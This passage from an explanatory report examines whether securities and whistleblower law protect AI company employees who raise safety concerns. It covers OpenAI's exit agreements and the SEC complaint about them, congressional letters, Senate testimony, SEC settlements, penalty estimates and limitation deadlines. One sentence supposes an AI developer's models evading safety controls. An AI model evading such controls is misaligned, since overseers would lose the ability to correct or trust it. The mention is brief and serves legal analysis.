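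Section 806 would not protect Noor for talking to a reporter, even if her concern were fraud. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court covering California ruled against two Boeing auditors who had told a newspaper about problems with the company's financial controls, holding that the section does not protect leaks to the press. If Noor reported a real fraud to the SEC and also spoke to a reporter, Larkfield could say that it fired her for the interview.

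People who want to warn the public therefore have to rely on public pressure. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. Sayidali and colleagues say the law gave him "scant protection" and credit press coverage with making OpenAI back down.

### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and one of OpenAI's main rivals, has just gone public. It filed its registration papers publicly on October 26, 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that the SEC had declared them effective on November 18, and the shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

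Anthropic's employees gained the protection of Section 806, which applies once a company registers its shares for trading or has to file regular reports. An engineer there who believes the company is misleading investors can now tell her manager and have a federal claim if it punishes her for doing so. This protection does very little for an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but believes investors know the truth about it.

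A listed company also needs an audit committee of independent directors, with a procedure for handling complaints about accounting and auditing. Employees must be able to use the procedure confidentially and anonymously. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because a few holders have most of the votes. That status exempts a company from some requirements for independent directors, but not from having the audit committee. An accountant who has found invented sales can use the required complaint procedure. A company may also accept safety complaints through it, but the law does not require this.

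The largest visible change is in what Anthropic tells the public about its risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) quotes an expert as saying, "This is not an ordinary technology risk". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

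These warnings can both help and hurt whistleblowers. They give an employee more statements to compare with what she sees at work. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, Google's parent, the same appeals court that decided *Tides* let investors sue over a warning that privacy failures could happen, because they alleged that the company already knew of one. An AI developer would run a similar risk if it warned that its models might evade safety controls when it knew that they already had. But frank warnings also protect a company, because investors who bought after reading a warning about human extinction will struggle to claim that the company hid that risk.

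A listed company must also have procedures for getting important information to the people who write its disclosures. The SEC relied on this duty in its 2023 case against Activision Blizzard, which it accused of lacking a proper system for collecting and assessing complaints of workplace misconduct. The agency could make the same argument about safety complaints that an engineer's manager never passed on. However, Peirce dissented in the Activision case and thought the theory had no obvious limit.

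A company going public must attach its important contracts and its executives' employment agreements to its filing, but usually not the standard confidentiality form that ordinary employees, such as engineers, sign. OpenAI's filing is secret, and the company does not have to publish it until 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Until then, outsiders cannot find out whether it mentions whistleblowing or confidentiality terms.

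State officials began pressing the SEC about OpenAI's listing before the company submitted its draft. On May 12, 2026, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and nine others wrote to Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, asking him to examine the company's filings closely. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) says they were concerned about Altman's personal investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. They feared that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of the shares, because those funds invest in pooled products that would include OpenAI. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* also presents the letter as a defence of public employees' pensions and individual investors. The letter was not a follow-up to the whistleblowers' complaint.

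OpenAI's employees will not have Section 806's protection until the company goes public. In September 2026 Altman ruled out a listing that year, saying there was a lot to do on safety and alignment (Ma 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Postponing the listing for the sake of safety leaves staff who raise problems internally without this protection for longer.

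Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects whistleblowers among Google DeepMind's American staff, because it covers subsidiaries whose finances appear in a listed parent company's consolidated accounts. But many DeepMind employees work in London, and American courts have generally refused to apply the section to people employed abroad.

### Is securities law a good tool for AI safety?

The case for using securities law is mostly practical. Section 21F already applies to private AI developers, lets people report anonymously and offers them up to 30% of what the SEC collects. Congress was still considering proposals for an AI whistleblower law in August 2026. AI companies also raise large sums from investors and often talk to them about safety, which gives employees many statements to check. Securities lawyers are used to this kind of case. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine often says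 that "everything is securities fraud", because almost any corporate scandal can become a claim that the company should have told its shareholders.

Critics object that the law protects the wrong people. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. He notes that the prospectus came out of the railway manias and argues that AI needs a second prospectus, for the public. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, treats the listing as a test of accountability and writes that "Anthropic's mission needs machinery". Critics in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) doubt that the company can keep putting safety ahead of commercial success once it has public shareholders.

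Consumer protection law comes closer to the public's interest than securities law does. In June 2026, state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records that included its internal policies on safety testing before product releases, according to The Next Web (2026). They appeared to be asking whether OpenAI had harmed its users, which does not depend on what investors knew. A law written for AI could go further. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends which disclosures, people and reporting channels such a law should protect, the same points on which securities law excludes many AI employees.

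The critics are right about the remedy. If the SEC took up Noor's complaint about the false statement, its lawyers would ask whether Larkfield had deceived the venture fund, not whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Larkfield might pay a penalty, tell investors that it had skipped the test and go on selling the model. Larkfield's lawyers would probably also advise it to say less about safety next time, since fraud is much harder to prove against a company that makes no claims. Still, investors would know about the missing test, and some might insist that Larkfield run it, if only because an accident could cost them their investment.

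## What did members of Congress ask OpenAI, and what did it answer?

In the summer of 2024, eight members of Congress asked Altman about both AI safety and employment contracts in three letters. They could raise these subjects together without first finding a securities violation. OpenAI replied to the first letter in writing and to the second with a press statement. No reply to the third has become public.

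OpenAI was not legally required to answer any of the letters. Congress compels companies to produce documents by subpoena, which a committee normally issues through its chair or by majority vote. Seven of the eight members wrote as individuals, including Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee at the time. Grassley signed as ranking member of the Budget Committee, its senior member from the minority party, so he did not control it. Ignoring a letter may still annoy a member who later chairs a committee, and Grassley became a committee chair the following year.

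### The five senators' questions

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, led the first letter, dated July 22 (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). Warner and two other Democrats, Ben Ray Luján and Peter Welch, signed it, as did Angus King, an independent. The senators asked twelve questions and wanted answers by August 13.

Most of the questions were about safety and security. The senators asked whether OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research, how it prevented foreign adversaries from stealing its models, and whether it would let government agencies test its next model before release. Four of the twelve questions concerned employees.

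The lawmakers asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements against current and former staff. They also asked it to remove any other term that could penalise employees for raising concerns publicly, such as a power to exclude them from tender offers. Exclusion matters because shares in a private company are hard to sell. An employee could keep all her equity but be unable to sell it if OpenAI shut her out of the sales it arranged.

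The senators also asked how staff could raise concerns about safety and cybersecurity, and whether anyone had complained about the company's cybersecurity. Finally, they noted that OpenAI's code of conduct requires suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation and a channel for whistleblowers, and asked whether OpenAI met that standard itself.

The senators took very little from the SEC complaint. A footnote links to The Washington Post's story about it, along with reports by Vox, The New York Times and The Post on safety staff resigning, a hack of OpenAI and rushed testing. But the senators did not mention the SEC, prior-consent clauses or award waivers, and they cited Vox for their question about non-disparagement. Their questions about contract terms dealt with public criticism, so OpenAI could have agreed to everything they asked about those terms and still had contracts that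 discouraged staff from writing to the SEC.

According to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024), Kohn told The Post that the requests were "not sufficient" to cure the chilling effect on employees. He asked what OpenAI was doing "to make OpenAI an organization that welcomes oversight". He still called congressional oversight "badly needed".

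Kohn commented before OpenAI had replied, so his criticism applies only to the senators' questions. It is a fair criticism of this letter, because the senators did not ask OpenAI to tell current or former staff that they could contact a regulator. They also had no power to order OpenAI to do so, which is one reason Kohn had gone to the SEC.

### OpenAI's reply of July 31

OpenAI soon posted several statements on X, including one about revising its employment contracts. The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* (2024) described them as "possibly in response" to the senators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, formally replied on July 31, almost two weeks before the deadline.

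Kwon pledged that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees unless the agreements were mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024). The exception is defensible, because a departing executive may have bargained for that promise and want to keep it. However, it left some people bound, and OpenAI has not said how many.

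Describing the same reply a week later, Warren and Trahan wrote that OpenAI had voided the provisions for all current and former employees. That would protect former employees more than a promise not to enforce the provisions, because a void clause no longer binds anyone, whereas a company might go back on its promise.

Kwon also described how staff could report problems, and the letter that Senator Warren's office (2024) published on August 8 quotes parts of his account. In March 2024, before Vox's report and the June complaint, OpenAI had introduced an "Integrity Line" for staff to anonymously raise concerns about AI safety or violations of law. Its employee handbook prohibited retaliation and allowed staff to report concerns to "any national, federal, state, or local government agency". Kwon added that OpenAI had told employees in May about the non-disparagement changes, and had sent another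 message and updated the relevant documents in July.

OpenAI came closest to answering the SEC complaint in the handbook passage, although the five senators had not asked about reports to regulators. The passage goes further in one respect than Rule 21F-17, which protects only communication with the SEC. An engineer worried about a dangerous model could rely on the passage when writing to an agency unconnected with securities.

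But a handbook is written for current employees. Someone who left in 2023 would have had her exit papers but no reason to see a later edition of the handbook. The quoted passage also does not address Kohn's allegation about award waivers, because it permits employees to report without stating whether they may accept a government award for doing so.

Kwon repeated OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety, which he said applied over multiple years. He also told the senators that OpenAI had consulted more than 100 outside experts about the risks of GPT-4o, the model it had released in May.

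### Grassley's three requests

Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on August 1, the day after Kwon's reply, and relied much more on the whistleblowers. He had a copy of the July 1 letter and was concerned that OpenAI's agreements "may be stifling" protected disclosures to regulators. He had been objecting to restrictive NDAs, mostly in federal agencies, for over a decade.

He also drew on the "right to warn" letter and on two articles in The Washington Post. One had broken the news of the SEC complaint. In the other, employees described how OpenAI had hurried GPT-4o through tests meant to catch catastrophic dangers so that it could launch on time. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois had told The Post, "We didn't cut corners on our safety process", while conceding that the launch was stressful for staff. Grassley used the episode to show why employees need to be able to reach regulators, but he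 did not ask about the testing itself. He wanted OpenAI to tell him by August 15:

- whether it had removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, with copies of the updated versions;
- how many requests it had received from employees since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, with the records of each request and whether OpenAI had allowed the disclosure;
- how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, with the basis and outcome of each.

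The second request is a clever test of the allegation that the contracts required OpenAI's prior consent. If employees had been asking OpenAI for permission to talk to the government, they evidently thought they needed it, and a single refusal would have been very damaging to the company. An answer that nobody had asked would have proved much less, because it could mean either that the contracts required no permission or that nobody was willing to identify themselves as a whistleblower by asking.

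The answer to the third question was probably at least one, because The Wall Street Journal had already reported the SEC's December 2023 subpoena over what OpenAI told investors. A full answer would have included the status of that inquiry and whether the SEC had opened another into the contracts. The SEC does not normally discuss its investigations, so OpenAI was more likely to provide this information.

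Grassley's staff had already spoken to OpenAI's on July 19 and July 29 and requested records. His spokesperson, Clare Slattery, said the request was for documents about past and current employment agreements and that OpenAI had not yet provided them, according to the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper that carried The Post's report. The staff's request was broader than the one in Grassley's letter, which sought only updated agreements. The older agreements matter more for judging the complaint, because readers can tell what OpenAI fixed only by comparing the updated contracts with earlier versions.

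OpenAI responded through the press. Bourgeois said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to raise issues with "any national, federal, state, or local government agency". She added that OpenAI had voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees in May and had since updated its documents. She did not mention the exception for mutual agreements. Her statement was more specific than the one Hannah Wong had given in July, which referred only to "protected disclosures" without defining them.

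The same day, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI wanted current and former staff to "feel comfortable" raising concerns. He said that in May the company had voided the non-disparagement terms and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity, a right he said it had never used.

If that is correct, it answers anyone who thought OpenAI had taken former employees' shares, but it is a weak answer to the SEC complaint. The SEC found that KBR had broken the rule even though it had no evidence that KBR had enforced its confidentiality statement. Neither Altman nor Bourgeois directly addressed Kohn's allegations about prior consent and award waivers, and Grassley would have learned more from a copy of the revised agreements than from either statement.

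### Warren and Trahan's questions

Warren and Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, drew on the July 1 letter more than other members did. They quoted all four of Kohn's alleged violations, though they misdated the complaint to July, and asked what OpenAI would do about the "code of silence" he had described. They had also read Kwon's reply and wrote many of their questions to test it. They asked for answers by August 22 to help them decide whether Congress needed to intervene.

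Their best question was which document governs if the handbook conflicts with an employment, severance or nondisclosure agreement. Everything OpenAI had said about protecting reports to the government was based on its policies, while Kohn's complaint was about its contracts. The permission in the handbook might do little to protect an employee who relied on it if the contracts prevailed. If the handbook prevailed, OpenAI could have removed much of the worry by saying so. That still would not have settled the legal question, because the SEC also considers what an employee reading the contract would think it forbids.

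The members of Congress asked for every version of the handbook since January 2022, which would have shown when OpenAI added the passage about government agencies. They also asked for the messages OpenAI sent to employees in May and July, and what else it had done to inform current and former staff. This second request was the closest to Kohn's concern about the chilling effect, because the messages would have shown whether OpenAI had told people that they could contact regulators or only that they could criticise the company.

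Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, what had come of them and whether OpenAI had penalised anyone who used the line. These are sensible questions about any hotline, since a lack of reports may mean that all is well or that nobody trusts it.

The rest of their letter drew on other reporting. They asked about releases that had bypassed safety review, citing a New York Times account of Microsoft testing an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from OpenAI's safety board. They also asked about Altman's investments, which The Wall Street Journal had valued at at least $2.8 billion. He held 7.6% of the social media company Reddit, and his stake gained $69 million when OpenAI announced a deal to use Reddit's content. He had also invested more than $1 million in the chip start-up Rain AI, and OpenAI had signed a letter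 of intent to buy $51 million of its chips.

Warren and Trahan argued that these interests might give Altman a reason to release products quickly and made whistleblower protection more important. The link to speed is rather loose, as they did not explain how buying chips would speed up a launch. They did not mention a stronger link to whistleblowing. Investors would want to know if a chief executive was steering a company's business towards firms he partly owned, and hiding it from them could be securities fraud. An employee who saw that happen would have something to report to the SEC, while most employees worried about a rushed safety test would not.

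### Did OpenAI ever send the documents?

There is no public sign that Grassley received the agreements or the answers to his other requests. In 2025, when he was chairman of the Judiciary Committee and promoting a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, his office recalled the letter to Altman in a press release, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but did not mention a reply. The release still refers to OpenAI's "alleged use of illegally restrictive NDAs", the year after he had asked to see the contracts. One would expect that wording if the contracts never arrived, although a careful press office might have kept "alleged" even if they had.

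No reply to Warren and Trahan is publicly known either. Congressional offices do not have to publish the replies they receive, so OpenAI may have answered one or both letters privately.

OpenAI may have answered the five senators because Kwon could meet most of their letter with commitments and descriptions of policy, which were also good publicity. It may have held back from Grassley, Warren and Trahan because they wanted contracts, internal records and numbers. A complaint about those same contracts was before the SEC, so OpenAI's lawyers would have had good reason to advise against giving them to politicians who could publish them. Nobody at OpenAI has publicly given this explanation, and without a subpoena the company did not have to give one.

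### What William Saunders told the Senate

On September 17, 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from four people who had worked at or overseen AI companies. One was William Saunders, who testified under oath. He had spent three years at OpenAI researching how to keep AI systems under human control, and had resigned that February.

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, asked the witnesses to expand on the need to protect whistleblowers (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Saunders replied that OpenAI gave every departing employee a restrictive non-disparagement agreement, and that anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity. The agreement also forbade people to tell anyone they had signed it. He said this had made him aware of the legal position of employees who want to talk about problems at their company.

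Saunders's account matches the exit papers that Vox published, and it supports Kohn's allegation that OpenAI made people keep their agreements secret. It does not establish the rest of the SEC complaint, because he described limits on criticism and did not tell the subcommittee that the agreement had stopped him or anyone else from contacting a regulator.

He then explained that insiders need to know who would understand their concern and have some ability to act on it, but that it was very unclear which parts of the government had expertise in which problems. His prepared remarks, *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), had called for "a clear point of contact, and legal protections for whistleblowing employees". The SEC's whistleblower office is a clear point of contact for someone reporting fraud, but its staff have no particular knowledge of whether a model could help someone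 make a biological weapon.

Saunders also wanted the law to protect people who report a suspected "harm or risk imposed on society", even if they do not suspect that anyone has broken the law. This would cover the disclosures that securities law leaves out, but it would be hard to draft, and Saunders did not suggest which reports should qualify. AI researchers often disagree about which risks are serious, so almost any internal argument about a launch could become a protected disclosure.

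Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, described the same uncertainty from the employee's side. She had taught herself when whistleblowing would breach an NDA, and said that anyone considering it was alone against a rich company and its lawyers. She wanted an agency that employees could call with a hypothetical question, and suggested that companies explain whistleblowing to staff when they join. Her second idea would cost little and reach people at about the time they sign their confidentiality agreements.

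Helen Toner, who had served on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, said that many worrying practices at AI companies are legal, so an employee has to guess, "is this enough of a financial issue that the SEC would cover me?" Blumenthal agreed that a failure to build safety features into a product might not be illegal, so a strict reading of the whistleblower laws might not cover a person who reported it.

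## Did the SEC act, and could it still?

By early December 2026, two and a half years after the June 2024 complaint, the SEC had taken no publicly known action over OpenAI's employment agreements. No order, lawsuit or notice of a closed investigation had become public. The agency can still legally bring a case, but it appears to have lost interest in cases of this kind. It is also losing the power to fine OpenAI over the older contracts as they age.

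### What the silence shows

In July 2024 Kohn told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint. The response could have been anything from an acknowledgment of receipt to a request to interview his clients. The Post could not determine whether an investigation had begun, and the SEC declined to comment to Law360.

The SEC's silence is consistent with several outcomes. Staff may have read the complaint and set it aside, or investigated and found too little to justify a case. They may have persuaded OpenAI to fix its contracts without a penalty, or they may still be investigating. The public can't tell which, because the SEC investigates in private and rarely announces that it has dropped a matter.

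If the SEC penalized OpenAI, the penalty would be public, because the SEC publishes its orders and files its lawsuits in open court. It publicizes them less than it used to, though. *Takeaways for SEC enforcement* (Flinn and Kornobis, 2025) reports one enforcement press release in September 2025, compared with 43 in September 2024. A small settlement with an obscure company could now go unnoticed for a while, but a settlement with OpenAI probably would not.

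Thirty months without news is only weak evidence that the SEC will not act on the OpenAI complaint, because earlier cases took very different lengths of time. Monolith settled five months after SEC staff first contacted it, but Brink's knew about its investigation by early 2018 and did not settle until June 2022.

Anyone could learn more by requesting the SEC's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The SEC may withhold investigative records if releasing them could interfere with enforcement proceedings, and it commonly gives that reason while an investigation is open. If it later releases a closing memo, the requester learns that the investigation is over.

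With OpenAI, the request would need careful wording. The SEC might refuse a request for everything it holds on the company because of its separate inquiry into what investors were told, and that refusal would reveal nothing about the employment agreements. A request limited to those agreements and Rule 21F-17 would avoid some of that confusion, though the SEC would still withhold anything that could identify the whistleblowers. SEC staff also often send a company a letter when they close an investigation without recommending action. If OpenAI received one about the agreements, it could settle the question by publishing it.

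### The September 2024 settlements

Two months after Kohn's letter, the SEC was still bringing cases over contracts much like the ones he described. On September 9, 2024, it announced settlements with seven public companies for a little over $3 million in total. ABC News' *SEC settles with 7 companies it says violated whistleblower protection rules* quotes Jason Burt, the Denver director who had also spoken for the agency about Monolith, as saying that making employees give up awards "severely impedes would-be whistleblowers".

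All seven companies had used contracts in which people waived their right to whistleblower awards. According to Davis Polk's *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies*, the SEC objected to the waivers even where the contracts expressly allowed people to file a charge with a government agency.

The largest penalty went to Acadia Healthcare, a Tennessee company that runs psychiatric facilities. The SEC's *In the Matter of Acadia Healthcare Company, Inc* (2024) quotes a typical clause, which let the employee take part in a government investigation but required them to give up "any right to share or participate in any monetary award" that resulted. The waiver in OpenAI's published exit release is much less explicit, and a lawyer could read it as covering only the employee's own claims.

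Acadia also had 56 agreements that barred people from complaining to any federal agency about past events. In the SEC's example, the employee had to promise to ask any agency that took up such a complaint to withdraw. Nothing in OpenAI's published release is as bad as that.

Two of the cases are also relevant to Kohn's allegation about prior consent. AppFolio, a property software company, and the credit bureau TransUnion had consulting agreements that let contractors give information to the government only when the law compelled them to, and only after notifying the company. According to Davis Polk, the SEC had never before applied the rule to a consulting agreement in an enforcement case. The precedent could matter for AI developers, whose contractors may see as much of a project as the staff do.

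The SEC did not fault any of the seven companies for a non-disparagement clause, so the settlements strengthen Kohn's allegations about money and consent more than his other two allegations.

BCLP's *SEC again cracks down on companies that restrict whistleblowers* (2024) lists the agreements in each case. Dividing each penalty by the number of agreements gives a surprisingly regular result:

| Company | Agreements | Penalty | Penalty per agreement |
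|---|---|---|---|
| Acadia Healthcare | 154 | $1,386,000 | $9,000 |
| AppFolio | 71 | $692,250 | $9,750 |
| a.k.a. Brands | 41 | $399,750 | $9,750 |
| TransUnion | 32 | $312,000 | $9,750 |
| LSB Industries | 16 | $156,000 | $9,750 |
| IDEX | 3 | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| Smart for Life | 2 | $19,500 | $9,750 |

The SEC did not publish a formula for the penalties, but five companies paid exactly the same amount per agreement, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Ceresney, June and Riewe also concluded that the number of agreements largely determined the penalties (*Settled Actions Reiterate SEC's Broad Interpretation of Rule 21F-17(a) Whistleblower Impediments*).

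The two exceptions may have simple explanations. IDEX, an industrial manufacturer, had only three bad agreements, so the SEC may have applied a minimum penalty of $75,000. The SEC set a lower penalty for Smart for Life, which sells health foods, because the company had reported only $8,890 in cash.

Acadia was the only one of the seven to start correcting its standard contracts before SEC staff contacted it, which may be why it paid about 8% less per agreement. OpenAI also began making changes early. If the SEC treated OpenAI the same way, acting first would have reduced its penalty somewhat but not prevented one.

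As in KBR, the SEC was not aware of anyone the clauses had silenced or of any attempt to enforce them. BCLP report that the SEC also required each company to make reasonable efforts to tell the people affected that they could contact the agency and accept an award. Kohn had asked for a similar notice to OpenAI's employees.

The settlements were almost certainly not a response to his letter. The agreements at issue date from 2019 to 2023, and the companies had negotiated terms with the SEC by early September. But the settlements do show that the agency considered such contracts worth pursuing when it received the OpenAI complaint.

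The SEC charged eleven firms under the rule in September 2024, including the seven public companies. On September 4, it settled with a broker-dealer and two affiliated advisers over agreements with clients, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC's Focus on Whistleblower Protection Practices Continues* (2024). On September 26, it brought a case against GQG Partners over nondisclosure agreements, according to Fenwick's *SEC Settles Seven Whistleblower Protection Actions* (2024). Covington told clients in *SEC Enforcement Sweep Reaffirms Focus on Anti-Whistleblower Provisions in Employee Agreements* (2024) that the agency was still investigating in this area.

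### The change of priorities in 2025

President Trump took office in January 2025, and Paul Atkins became the SEC's chair that spring. Atkins told staff in May that the cornerstone of the agency's mission was "to hold accountable those who lie, cheat, and steal." He wanted fewer cases based on creative readings of the securities laws and more fraud cases, particularly over fraud that hurts ordinary investors.

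Contract cases under Rule 21F-17 do not fit those priorities well, because they rest on a broad reading of "impede" and in most of them the SEC cannot identify anyone who lost money or kept quiet. In October 2025 Flinn and Kornobis, lawyers at K&L Gates, reviewed Atkins's first six months and listed the whistleblower protection rule among the areas in which the SEC had filed no new cases. No new cases appear to have become public in the following year either.

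The SEC has also brought fewer cases of every kind. The figures below come mainly from WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The SEC's fiscal year ends on September 30, so fiscal 2024 includes all the September 2024 settlements.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement actions | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Civil penalties | $2.1 billion | $1.3 billion, as adjusted by the SEC | $343 million |
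| Money returned to harmed investors | $345 million | $262 million | $731 million |
| Whistleblower awards | $255 million | $60 million | $158 million |

The number of actions fell by 22% in fiscal 2025 and by another 24% the next year, partly because of the agency's priorities and partly because it lost staff. Its leaders say they do not measure success by the number of cases, and they point to the money returned to investors. A case about employment contracts does not add to that figure. Acadia's penalty, for example, went to the government because no investor had lost money as a result of the clauses.

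The SEC still brings cases under rules that do not involve fraud. WilmerHale names several, including those on the custody of client assets, brokers' recommendations and the protection of customer data. The whistleblower rule is not among its examples, and it protects investors less directly than those rules do, by helping the SEC find out about fraud. But the firm expects a more active enforcement division, and says the SEC's leaders regard the past year as a starting point.

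A new investigation into OpenAI would also face a procedural obstacle that did not exist in 2024. SEC staff need a formal order before they can issue subpoenas. When Kohn wrote to Gensler, the enforcement director could approve that order, but since March 2025 it has required a majority vote of the commissioners. Staff can still ask OpenAI for documents informally. OpenAI could refuse, but it would have good reason to cooperate while it prepares for a stock market listing.

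Atkins has also said he wants to notify businesses of technical violations before taking enforcement action. If he regards a missing carve-out as technical, the SEC might simply tell OpenAI to correct its forms. This could help current employees, but people who left years ago would benefit only if OpenAI also wrote to them.

### The SEC's reports on whistleblowers

The SEC's annual whistleblower reports to Congress show that the award program is still running. The SEC awarded more than $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024, its third-highest annual total, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The total fell sharply in fiscal 2025 and partly recovered in 2026. Because awards come years after tips, these totals show little about how the SEC is treating tips it receives now.

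The fiscal 2025 report does not mention Rule 21F-17. It covers how SEC staff calculate awards and why they reject claims, but not employers that discourage people from reporting. Smoak found the 2026 report "thin on details" as well, but thought the program still had the agency's strong support.

The number of tips the SEC receives doesn't show what happened to the OpenAI complaint. Two people sent nearly half of the tips in fiscal 2025, and the same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Whistleblowers most often categorized their 2025 tips as market manipulation or fraudulent offerings.

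### What a case could have cost OpenAI

Federal law sets three maximum penalties per violation, adjusted for inflation. For a company in 2024, the lowest was about $115,000. The maximum rose to about $576,000 if the violation involved fraud or a deliberate or reckless disregard of a regulatory requirement. It rose to about $1.15 million if the violation also caused, or created a significant risk of, substantial losses to others, or brought the company a substantial gain.

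The total therefore depends mostly on what the SEC counts as a violation. OpenAI could argue that it took one action, adopting a standard contract, and so committed one violation. The SEC could answer that OpenAI took a new action each time it had someone sign.

Acadia's settlement suggests that the SEC prefers the second approach. The $1,386,000 penalty was more than the highest tier allows for a single violation, so the agency must have counted at least two. Because Acadia settled, the case doesn't show how a judge would count violations.

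The table below applies different methods to 500 OpenAI agreements, a round figure based on the outside estimate of how many former employees may have signed exit papers. The last column applies the usual award range of 10% to 30%.

| Method | Penalty for 500 agreements | Whistleblower award |
|---|---|---|
| One violation, lowest tier | Up to $115,000 | None |
| Health Net's 2016 rate, about $567 per agreement | About $283,000 | None |
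| The most common September 2024 rate, $9,750 per agreement | About $4.9 million | About $490,000 to $1.5 million |
| One violation per agreement, lowest tier | Up to about $57.6 million | Up to about $17.3 million |

The September 2024 rate is the best guide to what the SEC would have sought that year, because it comes from seven cases settled on the same day. But none of those companies had more than 154 bad agreements, and the SEC has imposed much smaller penalties per person when a company used a standard form widely. The penalty against Brink's was about $33 to $50 for each person hired under its restrictive contract. If the main problem at OpenAI was the confidentiality agreement that every new employee signed, the SEC might have treated OpenAI more like Brink's.

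Even a $57.6 million penalty would be small for a company hoping to be valued at more than $1 trillion. The order's bad publicity and required notices would probably have mattered more to OpenAI.

The whistleblowers could receive an award only if the penalty exceeded $1 million. A penalty of $225,000, like Monolith's, would have earned them nothing, even if their complaint had led to the case. At $9,750 per agreement, the SEC would have had to count at least 103 agreements to pass the threshold. Of the seven companies that settled in September 2024, only Acadia paid more than $1 million.

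If the penalty passed $1 million, the whistleblowers could expect an award near the top of the range. Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30% when the award would be $5 million or less. The presumption does not apply if the person took part in the wrongdoing, delayed unreasonably or interfered with the company's own reporting system, and the SEC can set it aside if the person gave only limited help. On a $4.9 million penalty, 30% is about $1.5 million, which several whistleblowers would share.

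A penalty as large as J.P. Morgan's $18 million would allow an award of $1.8 million to $5.4 million. Because the top of that range is above $5 million, the SEC would not presume the maximum and would have to weigh how useful the information was. That could be a problem for the whistleblowers, because Vox had already published an OpenAI exit agreement before the June complaint, and the SEC might ask how much their exhibits added. But if the exhibits included the unpublished joining agreement, they probably added a lot.

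### How long the SEC has

Under a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 2462, the government generally has five years to start a case for a civil penalty. The Supreme Court held in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013) that the five years in an SEC penalty case start when the violation happens, even if the agency discovers it much later.

If the violation happens when someone signs, each OpenAI contract has its own deadline for the SEC to seek a penalty. That deadline is May 2029 for an exit agreement signed in May 2024, the month OpenAI said it would stop enforcing its non-disparagement terms. The deadline may be slightly later for some agreements that new employees signed, because OpenAI did not report updating its documents until July 2024.

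The SEC is already losing the ability to seek penalties over OpenAI's older agreements. When the whistleblowers filed in June 2024, it could have sought penalties for agreements going back to June 2019. By early December 2026, it could go back only to December 2021, which ruled out penalties for two and a half years of earlier agreements.

The SEC might try to avoid the five-year deadline by arguing that a restrictive contract violates the rule for as long as it remains in force, since it may discourage the employee every day. Courts are often reluctant to extend a deadline because an old act still has effects, so the SEC could not count on winning. It would have a stronger claim if OpenAI had threatened to enforce an old contract, because the threat would be a new act with its own five-year deadline.

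OpenAI and the SEC may also have agreed to pause the limitations period. Companies under investigation often sign these tolling agreements, which give the agency more time in return for a chance to negotiate before it files a case. The agreements are usually private, so if there is an investigation, the actual deadlines may be later than those calculated from the dates alone.

The SEC could still seek remedies other than money after it can no longer fine OpenAI for the older agreements. A law enacted in January 2021 gives it ten years to seek an injunction or a cease-and-desist order, which requires a company to stop breaking a rule. For a contract signed in May 2024, that means until May 2034. In a settlement, the SEC could also ask OpenAI to notify the people who signed. The whistleblowers would receive no award from such a case unless it also brought in more than $1 million.

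Delay can hurt whistleblowers too. The SEC reduced eight awards in fiscal 2025 because people had waited unreasonably long to report, and it warned in its annual report for that year that late tips can leave it without time to bring a claim. The OpenAI whistleblowers are unlikely to have that problem, since they filed within about six weeks of Vox's first report.

The next president takes office on January 20, 2029. An SEC chair appointed after that date who wanted to revive the complaint would have less than four months to seek penalties for exit agreements signed in mid-May 2024, and would be too late for those signed in 2023.

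## What changed at OpenAI and in the law, and did the complaints cause it?

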